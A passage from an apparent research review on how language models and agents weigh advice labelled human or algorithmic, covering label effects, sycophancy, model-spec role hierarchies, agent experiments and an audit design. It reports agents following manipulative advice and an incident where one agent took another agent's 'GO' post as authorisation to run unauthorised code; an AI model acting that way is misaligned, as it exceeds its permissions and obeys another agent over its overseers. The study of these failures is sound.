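| True | 46.2% (18 of 39) | 61.3% (19 of 31) |
| Swapped | 84.6% (33 of 39) | 54.5% (18 of 33) |

In the first row, the models clearly preferred the machine's version, which shows the text effect. The label effect is the difference between the second and third rows, about 38 points in favour of whichever text carried the human label. Averaging those two rows balances out the labels and gives 65%, so the models still leaned towards the machine's text. With the true labels alone, the figure is 46%, which looks almost neutral because the two strong preferences nearly cancelled out.

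Suppose the two texts came from applicants for a writing job, one who worked alone and one who used a model. With no labels, the applicant who worked alone would win 21% of the time. If both truthfully disclosed how they had worked, that would rise to 54%. The applicant who used a model therefore has a strong reason to say nothing. Falsely claiming to have worked alone would help that applicant slightly more, although the 85% in the table also depends on the rival's text being falsely labeled as AI.

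The numbers come from one exercise and will not transfer to real applications. Across all 30 styles, the models had no preference between the unlabelled texts. The health answers are better evidence that the two effects occur together, because all eight models showed both effects there.

The usual remedy, hiding the author's name, removes the label effect if the filename is hidden too, but it doesn't change the text effect. In the science-fiction case, hiding the labels would make the outcome more lopsided, because the label was counteracting the model's preference for the machine's text. To detect that preference, a reviewer has to compare the model's choices with those of people who read the same unlabelled texts.

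Labels may also become harder to avoid. According to Popov, EU law has required language models to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2026. An applicant who leaves the mark in place could get a lower score from a judge that reads it, while one who removes it would keep whatever advantage the machine's style brings.

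## Which human explanations can apply to a model?

A person may refuse an algorithm's forecast because they want to stay in charge, while a model may refuse it because of something it learned from text. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) groups the causes of human aversion into personal needs such as agency, general discomfort with technology, and beliefs about whether an algorithm suits the task.

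This grouping roughly indicates which explanations can carry over to a model. People write down beliefs such as "an algorithm can't choose a romantic partner", so a model can learn them. A need, however, requires a judge with something at stake. A model may still write as if it had the need, but then it is probably imitating people, and changing the text it was trained on should change its behaviour.

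### Expecting machines to be perfect

One explanation for the 2015 betting results is that people expect a machine to be almost perfect, so a single error counts heavily against it. Sunstein and Gaffe call the result "asymmetrical forgiveness", meaning that people react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a human's.

A judge with such expectations could react this way without making a reasoning error. Suppose the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a machine is always right and a 20% chance that it is right only 60% of the time. The judge then gives the machine's next forecast a 92% chance of being right (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6). One error rules out the first possibility, and the figure falls to 60%. Suppose the judge also expects a human to be right 80% of the time, as if it had seen 8 correct forecasts out of 10. One error lowers that figure only to 73% (8 out of 11), so the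 judge now expects the human to be right more often than the machine, although each has made one mistake.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites an almost opposite idea, which Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986. He suggested that people believe algorithms will necessarily err but humans are capable of perfection. On this view, people expect the algorithm's errors and reject it because they see no hope of a perfect forecast from it. The confidence ratings from the first MBA study fit this idea a little better, since participants who had seen no forecasts gave the statistical model only a middling rating.

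Both ideas require the judge to expect different things of humans and machines. A language model could learn such expectations from text, but there is little evidence that they make it judge machines more harshly. GPT-4 penalised machines and humans almost equally for errors of the same size. In the ten-case bets, most of the 2024 models chose the algorithm too often, even though the prompt listed its errors. The best evidence of harsher judgement of machines is that GPT-3.5 rarely chose the statistical model after seeing only that model's forecasts, but the conversation contained no record for the other option.

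Researchers could test the explanation by giving a human adviser and a machine adviser identical records and asking a model how likely each is to be right next time, before the first outcome and after each one. If the model expects the machine to be perfect, its estimate for the machine should start very high and drop sharply after the first error. If the gap between the two estimates stays the same after every outcome, the model is responding to the advisers' labels rather than their errors.

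### Overconfidence in one's own answer

People may also reject an algorithm because they overrate their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that fewer people bet on an algorithm over their own estimate than over another participant's. For this explanation to apply to a model, the model must have an answer of its own, recognise it as its own and overrate it.

A model can meet these conditions if its earlier answer is still in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then supplied advice from an invented second LLM with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this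 way, because people remember what they answered. The researchers had already measured the model's confidence from its output probabilities, so they knew it even when the answer was hidden.

When the adviser disagreed with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, the model changed its answer in 39.2% of trials with its first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information.

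The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues said that the visible answer came from a different LLM, so Gemma was not simply sticking to whatever answer it was shown. GPT-3.5 had similarly favored its own forecasts in the 2024 conversations.

Yet Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Probability theory says how far a judge should move when an adviser picks the other of two answers:

new odds of the first answer = old odds × (1 − adviser's accuracy) ÷ adviser's accuracy

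Suppose the judge is 80% sure of its answer (odds of 4 to 1), and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The new odds are 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so the judge's confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount when the adviser disagreed. In this example, its confidence would fall by 43 points to 37%, and it would switch to the adviser's answer. When the adviser agreed, the average change was 1.1 times the ideal amount, so Gemma did not overreact to all advice.

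When the first answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it. In the example, the advice would lower confidence by 34 points and the boost would raise it by 21, leaving it at 67%. This is close to the correct 63% only because two errors nearly cancel out. Across the experiment, Gemma was about 9 points too confident in this condition.

An ideal judge should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares that threshold with the confidence level below which Gemma switched more often than not when its first answer was hidden.

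| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal judge switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-way question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss. Gemma still usually changed an answer in which it had 70% confidence when such an adviser disagreed.

The adviser was always another LLM, so the experiment can't show whether a model resists advice from machines more than advice from humans. Overconfidence would also make a judge give less weight to all advice, whether human or machine. It can explain why a judge prefers its own answer to an algorithm's, but not why it prefers a cardiologist's answer to an algorithm's.

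GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement too, but the researchers could not check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. All of these models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different experiments. Kawada and Kellis found in 2026 that models gave up much of their initial leaning when they received outside evidence, which resembles Gemma's overreaction. But newer models differ widely, and Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions far less often than Claude Sonnet 5. Neither result shows whether models still stick to their first answer more when they can see it.

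A better test would repeat the latitude experiment with human and machine advisers of equal stated accuracy, and vary whether the visible first answer is attributed to the model or to someone else. If overconfidence is the cause, attributing the answer to someone else should make the model more open to both advisers by about the same amount. A preference for one kind of adviser would remain whoever was credited with the answer.

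### Wanting control

Using an algorithm can mean giving up the decision. In their 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using their own forecasts and using the statistical model's, which some participants were allowed to adjust. The table shows how many chose the statistical model's forecasts in a laboratory study with 288 participants and an online study with 816.

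| What participants could change | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

The hope of correcting the model's errors can hardly explain the jump from 47% to 68%, because adjusting by 2 percentiles could reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if every adjustment went in the right direction. Participants who could adjust by 2 percentiles also didn't use the full range, and moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. People who could adjust the forecasts also used the model more and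 made smaller errors.

However, people also want control over advice that comes from other people. In a supplementary study, people preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The wish for control therefore explains a reluctance to hand over decisions to anyone, which looks like algorithm aversion when the only alternative to the algorithm is the person's own judgement.

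A model could share this motive only if it cared about who decides. The existing experiments give no evidence that models do, and in most of them the model made the final decision anyway. The main exception is GPT-3.5's choice between "Myself" and "Statistical Model", but attachment to its own answers explains that choice just as well.

Developers also train models to leave control with people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under OpenAI's current rules, its models should support human oversight and correction. A model should warn users about a bad decision but let them make it. A model trained this way might recommend that a doctor, not an algorithm, have the final say. That answer would look like algorithm aversion, but it would result from a rule about keeping people in control, not from the model's own desire for control.

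Researchers could offer a model the same choices that Dietvorst and colleagues offered people, and add a human forecaster whose figures the model could or could not adjust. If the model's choices depend only on accuracy, it should use the forecasts more often when it can adjust them by 10 percentiles than when it can adjust them by 2. If its choices depend on having control, both limits should increase its use of the forecasts about equally, and the increase should disappear when someone else makes the adjustments.

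### Blame and betrayal

Betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, seems to push people towards machines. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market where people could delegate to a human or an algorithmic adviser, with the same risk of betrayal from either. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to the human but not to the algorithm. Refusing the human's advice lowered people's later earnings by 20%.

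Blame can have the same effect. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid personal consequences if the projections are wrong. They also mention moral and emotional qualms that push people away from algorithms in decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Whether blame produces aversion or appreciation therefore depends on which choice is easier to defend afterwards.

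These motives require a judge that can suffer a loss or face consequences. The models that bet $100 in the experiments had no money to lose, and no employer or patient could hold them responsible. But a model can learn the argument that a doctor is accountable and an algorithm is not, and then rate the doctor as more trustworthy because of that belief rather than a fear of blame.

A test for betrayal aversion would keep the error rate of a human or algorithmic adviser the same and change only the reason for the errors. The adviser would either make honest mistakes or earn a commission on bad recommendations. If the model showed human-like betrayal aversion, dishonesty would reduce its reliance on the human more than on the algorithm, even though the expected loss was the same. To test for blame, researchers could specify in the prompt who would be held responsible for a bad outcome.

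### Believing that a case is unique

People may feel that an algorithm would miss what is special about them. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues offers indirect support for this, because people favoured the human when a task seemed to need personalisation, even when AI seemed more capable. But coders, not participants, judged which tasks needed personalisation, so the result doesn't show that people believed their own cases were unique.

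Sunstein and Gaffe list a related belief about the adviser, that certain human experts have unique knowledge that algorithms are unlikely to have or use. The investment experts who doubted an AI's advice to invest held such a belief, because they thought the decision required tacit knowledge.

A model has no illness or loan application of its own, so it can't believe in the usual sense that its own case is special, though it could treat its user's case as special. The belief that experts have unique knowledge doesn't depend on having a personal case, so it is a more likely cause of the high trust that the 2024 models expressed in human experts.

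Researchers could separate the two beliefs by giving a model the same medical problem while varying who the patient is and what information the algorithm received. If the model believes that its user's case is unique, it should favour the doctor more when the patient is the user than when the patient is a stranger. If it believes that the doctor has unique knowledge, it should favour the doctor less after learning that the algorithm received every fact the doctor had.

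### Copying what people do

The simplest explanation for human-like behaviour in a model is that it copies what it has read about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how far such copying goes in two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, by putting descriptions of people's behaviour into the prompt.

In one experiment, models read about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They also read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas and so on. These choices are not evidence of a preference for either currency, because anyone would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, and every GPT-4o response described people as preferring Tenits.

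In a similar experiment, where people did prefer one currency, the model copied that preference less when doing so reduced the expected winnings. The preference determined the choice of 37.5% of the model's simulated participants when following it cost nothing, and 17.0% when following it halved the expected winnings.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They measured it with a coefficient that is 1 when losses and gains count equally. For example, a judge that accepts an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, but refuses when the loss is $5, has a coefficient of 1.35, the average of 6 ÷ 4 and 6 ÷ 5.

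Both models were more loss averse after reading that people were loss averse, and the size of the experiment described in the prompt (43 or 10,583 people) made no significant difference. The abstracts of real research papers also affected the models. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people (1.96), and 1.04 after one that reported almost none (1.07). Qwen's coefficients after the same two abstracts were 1.17 and 1.05.

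Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, since the models copied behaviour that the papers described as a bias. But the prompts with abstracts included an instruction to answer using only the information provided. A model that followed this instruction would base its choices on the paper even if it had no general tendency to copy people. The currency experiments and the one with invented participants are better evidence of that tendency, because Yechiam and Tarabeih describe no such instruction for them.

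None of this directly tests how models take advice, and text in a prompt may not affect a model the way text in training data does. But the results suggest that a model that copies people when doing so does little harm to its performance should resemble them more in trust ratings, where it has no performance record, than in bets, where the record shows which adviser is better. This is roughly what happened in 2024, when the models' ratings favoured humans but their bets didn't.

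Copying from human text can also explain opposite results, because people have written both that algorithms are cold and unreliable and that formulas outperform experts. After seeing a result, a researcher can usually find a text that fits it. The model's training data may also include the original human studies.

Researchers can test this explanation only if they choose the text in advance. They could show one copy of a model an invented report that people in some profession trust algorithms more than colleagues, show another copy the opposite report, and ask both to choose between a human adviser and an algorithm with the same record. If the choices follow the reports, the model is copying the preference it read about. Researchers could test whether the same happens with attitudes learned in training by training two copies on different collections of text.

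### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot on human preferences after it has learned to predict text. People compare answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Since people often like answers that agree with them, a model can learn to agree too readily, a problem called sycophancy. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may be why Gemma overreacted to disagreement.

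They also argue that sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. They expect a sycophantic model to overweight both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma overweighted mainly disagreement. Gemma was also less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer.

Preference training could produce something that looks like algorithm aversion, because it teaches a model to please its user, who is normally human. If the user believes one thing and an algorithm predicts another, the model may side with the user to please them. This explanation is weaker when the human adviser is a third party. In the experiments with groups, ordinary humans had no more influence than AI systems.

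Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models that have not had this training. For a model with published weights, researchers could compare the versions from before and after preference training. They could give each version the same claim, presented either as the user's own opinion or as something the user heard from a stranger. If training for agreement is the cause, the difference between the weight given to the user's opinion and the weight given to the stranger's should grow after training.

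### Order, counting and memory

Three features of how models process a prompt can look like a preference for humans or machines. One is sensitivity to the order of the inputs. Experimenters can shuffle the order of the advisers, as Bo and colleagues did, but in many working systems the user's message always comes before a tool's result. A model that gives more weight to recent text would seem to favour machines. Swapping the order while keeping the labels would reveal this.

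Another possible explanation is poor counting. If miscounting caused the mistakes in the ten-case bets, they should disappear when the prompt gives the totals, such as "right in 9 of 10 cases", instead of the list. Any preference that remains can't be due to miscounting.

A person who has seen an algorithm fail may remember it for months, but a model normally starts a new conversation without a record of earlier ones unless the system saves it. A model can also lose part of the record within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that ChatGPT may shorten very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant information, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

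Suppose an algorithm was right in 95 of 100 cases, but four of its five errors were among the last ten. A model that sees only those ten cases would estimate the algorithm's accuracy at 60%. The model's low trust would look like a harsh reaction to errors, even though it was reasonable given the cases the model saw. Researchers could test whether the missing cases explain the low trust by giving one copy of the model the full record and another only the last ten cases.

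### Ranking inputs by role

Developers also train models to rank inputs by role, and nothing in the human experiments corresponds to this. A role is a technical label that the application attaches to each message, such as "user" or "tool". It determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI used the following order, from highest to lowest:

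| Level of authority | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or situation |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application with the model |
| User | Whoever uses the application |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override |
| None | The model's own earlier messages, tool results and quoted text |

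OpenAI replaced these rules on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the order of authority "remains fundamentally unchanged".

Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, has a similar ranking. According to its chapter *Understanding Principals*, Claude acts for three types of principals, which warrant different treatment and trust: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products with Claude) and users. Other AI agents, tool results, documents and search results are not principals.

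A source can be credible without having the authority to give instructions. A cook should believe a kitchen thermometer over the head chef's guess about the oven's temperature, even though the cook takes orders from the chef. OpenAI drew this distinction in the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, which told models to treat any instructions inside tool results or quoted text as information (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). A model should therefore ignore a web page's instruction to delete a file, but it can still believe the page's forecast of tomorrow's weather.

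Training a model to obey users over tools might also teach it to believe users over tools. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges the general risk that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

Such a spillover would be easy to mistake for trust in humans, because humans usually write the user messages and software usually produces the tool results. Suppose a user predicts sales of 400 units, a forecasting tool returns 520, and the model reports 420. We can't tell from that number alone whether the model favoured a human over an algorithm or a user message over a tool result.

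The user role also doesn't reliably identify a human. In the 2025 rules, it covers input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A program can therefore write in that role, and a model that defers to the role would defer to the program too.

Role can't easily explain the results of the main experiments on trust ratings and bets, because the same prompt described both advisers. The same is true of the experiments in which a user reported what experts, friends or LLMs had answered. A model might still connect the word "algorithm" with tools and the word "expert" with users, but that would be an indirect effect of the training.

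Kawada and Kellis's experiment also provides some evidence against a simple spillover. Numbers from software tools swayed models more than the same numbers from users, even though tools have no authority under OpenAI's rules. So models can rely on information from a source whose instructions they are not supposed to follow. But the tools seemed likely to be accurate, and a source's role could still matter when two sources seem equally reliable.

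A direct test would vary the source label (human or algorithm) independently of the message role (user or tool). The human and the algorithm would have the same record of accuracy. Each would give only a forecast, not an instruction, because a model would be right to follow a user's instruction over a tool's. The researchers would put the human's forecast in the user message and the algorithm's in the tool message, then swap them.

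| What drives the model's choice | Human in the user message, algorithm in the tool result | Algorithm in the user message, human in the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in humans | Follows the human | Follows the human |
| Deference to users | Follows the human | Follows the algorithm |
| Trust in algorithms | Follows the algorithm | Follows the algorithm |
| Trust in tool results | Follows the algorithm | Follows the human |

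## How do working agents handle advice, and can it be corrected?

Most experiments on how models treat human and machine advice test a single response to a single prompt. A working agent browses the web, makes purchases or edits code, and may receive advice from a source whose motives it doesn't know. Experiments from 2026 show that agents readily follow such advice, even when it is harmful. They provide much less evidence about whether agents treat human and machine advisers differently.

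### Browsing, shopping and merging code

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 on three kinds of task. In the web task, the agent followed links between sites to find a video game download without landing on a virus. In the shopping task, it chose the best of four listings for the same item while avoiding a scam. In the coding task, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which properly fixed a security flaw.

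Another model, GPT-5, acted as the adviser. The researchers gave it the correct solution and told it either to help the agent or to steer the agent away from the best choice. In one example, the harmful adviser recommended a vintage convertible because it cost half as much as its rivals, while the helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low.

| Task | No advice | Harmful advice | Good advice |
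|---|---|---|---|
| Web (4 problems) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Shopping (10 problems) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Coding (10 problems) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average success | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Harmful advice cut success by about 41 points, and good advice raised it by about 20. In the shopping task, agents with a harmful adviser did slightly worse than picking a listing at random (25%). Harmful advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success from 75% to 0% on the web task but only from 70% to 60% on the coding task. Doing well without advice did not reliably predict doing well with harmful advice (r = 0.28, p = .25).

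Only the web task required several steps. Its 50-point drop suggests that agents still follow advice readily when they work for longer, but four problems are too few to show whether longer work makes this worse.

The study also can't show algorithm aversion or appreciation, because Robinson and colleagues described the adviser only as external and did not vary whether it was human or machine. Their results do show how readily agents follow advice.

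### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

Robinson and colleagues also asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. They conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but didn't because they trusted the adviser too readily. The evidence for this is weaker in the web task, where good advice averaged only 0.05.

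Kawada and Kellis found a similar pattern on logic problems. Models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when an outside source proposed it. Telling an agent to check the advice it receives may therefore lead it to check correctly without changing what it does.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face included a real example of this risk. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

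### Keeping the advice away from the decision

Robinson and colleagues' remedy is a "vigilance harness", a program that splits each decision into separate queries so that persuasive wording can't influence all of them. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the advice and extracts the recommended action.
2. In a separate query, the model rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
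3. The program uses the rating to update its belief that the adviser is helpful, which starts at 0.5.
4. In another separate query, the model chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.
5. If the two actions differ, the program follows the adviser only if its belief in the adviser is higher than the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

For the update in step 3, the program treats (1 + rating) ÷ 2 as the likelihood of that rating if the adviser is helpful, and the remainder as its likelihood if the adviser is harmful. Bayes' rule turns these into a target belief, and the program moves part of the way there:

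new belief = old belief + 0.5 × size of rating × (target belief − old belief)

Suppose the model rates the advised action at 0.8. The likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, so the target belief is 0.9. The new belief is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.66. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time without advice would still keep its own choice.

The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning in the prompt that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative. The last column below assumes that good and harmful advice are equally common.

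| Method | Success with harmful advice | Success with good advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The harness protected agents much better than the warning did, but it removed most of the benefit of good advice. On these averages, ignoring the adviser would have worked about as well as using the harness. An agent with no remedy would do better than one with the harness if the adviser were helpful in more than about 68% of tasks. That calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but a team might accept more missed bargains to avoid one virus.

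Robinson and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to the agents' high success without advice, which left them little reason to listen. The update rule also contributes, because a single perfect rating can raise the belief to at most 0.75. In the shopping and coding tasks, which involve a single choice, an agent with a 71% success rate would need to rate the advice above about 0.9 before the harness followed it, but good shopping advice averaged only 0.65.

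The same arithmetic explains the effect of changing the estimate of the agent's ability. The belief can't fall below 0.25 after one rating, so the harness always followed the adviser in these two tasks when the ability estimate was set at 0.2, and success under harmful advice was 0%. If the belief carried over from one task to the next, a reliable adviser would have more chance to gain influence.

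The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In an additional experiment with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the simple warning worked better than the harness.

### Have agent studies varied the adviser?

Studies of code review, medicine and forecasting each cover part of the comparison between human and machine advisers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions on real software projects were adopted, compared with 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions. But the suggestions differed, and the adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in the code's size and complexity. The gap may therefore reflect the quality of the suggestions rather than the reviewer's identity. The study also did not test language models as judges.

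*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records. Each model listed possible diagnoses, either alone or after seeing a clinician's list. An expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, although some of them may have copied it from the list. A misleading list, which left out the correct diagnosis, made them 5.4 points less likely to include it. The study did not compare clinicians' advice with advice from an AI.

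*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) found that agents in longer search and service tasks followed most advice exactly or in part, but it did not vary the source of the advice either. The forecasting experiment by Feng and colleagues compared human and machine labels and found a small penalty for advice labeled as human, but GPT-4 only had to combine two numbers in each round. None of these studies gave an agent the same advice from a human and from a machine during a multi-step task.

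### When does hiding the source help?

The most direct remedy for source bias is to remove the source labels. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this in debates between copies of the same model, where the prompt normally labels each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. On medical questions, when Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with a peer, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19%. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one fell by 64%, while corrections of wrong answers fell by only 15%.

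Copies of the same model are about equally reliable, so these markers contained no useful information about accuracy. A label can also describe something irrelevant, such as the author's nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements under ten labelling conditions. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points compared with no label, and by about 24 points on international relations. Hiding the author's nationality would remove that effect.

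When advisers differ in accuracy, however, a judge does better if it can tell them apart. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and another 60%, and their errors are independent. A judge that can identify the better adviser can follow it and be right 90% of the time. A judge that can't has to guess whenever they disagree, so its accuracy falls to 75%, which is still better than the 60% it would get if bias led it to always follow the weaker adviser. If the team knows the advisers' records, it can replace the labels "human" and "AI" with those records, which keeps the useful information.

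Telling a model how confident its adviser is can also help. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's input admitting uncertainty about their reasoning. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the gains from expert input. The statement accompanied both kinds of input, so it acted as a general caution and gave no clue to which clinician was right.

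### Do swapping, totals and reasoning help?

Running a comparison twice with the labels swapped can cancel a label's average effect. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, models chose the AI text an average of 47% of the time across the true and swapped labels, close to the 49.4% without labels. Making the models' output fully deterministic did not remove the bias. Swapping the order of the advisers can cancel the average effect of position in the same way.

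Averaging the two runs discards any useful information in the label, just as hiding the label does. Swapping the labels is therefore most useful for flagging cases for human review. A person should look at any case where the agent's decision changes when only the names are swapped.

Showing an adviser's record as a total instead of a list of cases should help most when the model is weak and the record is long. The betting experiments by Bo and colleagues used only lists, so they can't show how much a total would help. A model may also make little use of the total, just as some models made little use of a source's stated reliability.

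In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, asking for reasoning first nearly removed the gap between AI and human peers, but reasoning can also make a model harder to correct. When Lopez and colleagues increased GPT-5's reasoning, it kept 94% of its correct diagnoses against a wrong argument, up from 54%, but corrected 26% of its wrong diagnoses after a good argument, down from 86%. More reasoning had no consistent effect on how much misleading input harmed Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

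### An audit for a working agent

A team can test its own agent on past cases with known outcomes. It first records what the agent does without advice, then gives it the same advice under different descriptions:

| What to vary | Versions |
|---|---|
| Source label | Human, AI |
| Expertise | Specialist, no stated expertise |
| Record | Right in 9 of 10 cases, right in 5 of 10, no record |
| Order | Advice before the other evidence, advice after it |

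Combining these gives 24 versions of each case. Six more versions, one for each combination of record and order, have no source label or stated expertise and serve as a baseline. With 100 cases, the audit needs 3,000 runs, of which 1,200 have a human label and 1,200 an AI label. If the runs were independent, they would measure the difference in how often the agent follows each label to within about 4 percentage points. Repeated runs on the same case are not fully independent, so adding cases is better than adding repetitions.

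The wording of the advice, including any argument, has to stay the same when the label changes. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when a wrong suggestion came with reasons and 74% of the time without them. GPT-5 did so 46% of the time with reasons and 17% without. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of a label. The advice must also be right about as often as the stated record implies, or the agent would be correct to distrust the record.

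The team should measure what the agent does, since a model's stated trust can differ from its choices. For a numerical forecast, the measure is the weight of advice. When the agent sees advice from two advisers at once, the team can estimate a weight for each adviser and one for the agent's first forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri did this with people who saw two AI recommendations, and found weights of 0.37 and 0.28 for the recommendations and 0.35 for the person's own forecast. For a task with several steps, the team should record the agent's next action and the final outcome, because an agent may recover from bad advice.

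These weights need a standard of comparison. If the agent's and adviser's errors are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for a numerical forecast is:

best weight of advice = agent's average squared error ÷ (agent's average squared error + adviser's average squared error)

If the agent's typical error is 20 and the adviser's is 10, the best weight on the advice is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8. The team can also try every weight from 0 to 1 on past cases and see which gives the smallest error. This method doesn't require the agent's and adviser's errors to be independent.

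For yes/no questions, *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) uses a rule from 1982 that gives each adviser a vote based on accuracy:

weight of vote = logarithm of (accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

An adviser who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better adviser should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, but not six. An adviser who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their advice counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

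This rule also assumes independent errors. Kawada and Kellis found that a source that makes the same mistakes as the model it advises does more damage than one that makes random mistakes equally often. An AI adviser built on the same model as the agent may therefore deserve less weight than its accuracy alone would justify, and an audit should count how often the two make the same mistake.

Suppose the best weight for a piece of advice is 0.8, but the agent gives it 0.6 when it is labeled as human and 0.4 when it is labeled as AI. The gap of 0.2 is algorithm aversion, and both weights are too low. Lowering the weight for human-labeled advice to 0.4 would remove the bias but make the forecasts worse, so the team has to check the agent's accuracy as well as the gap.
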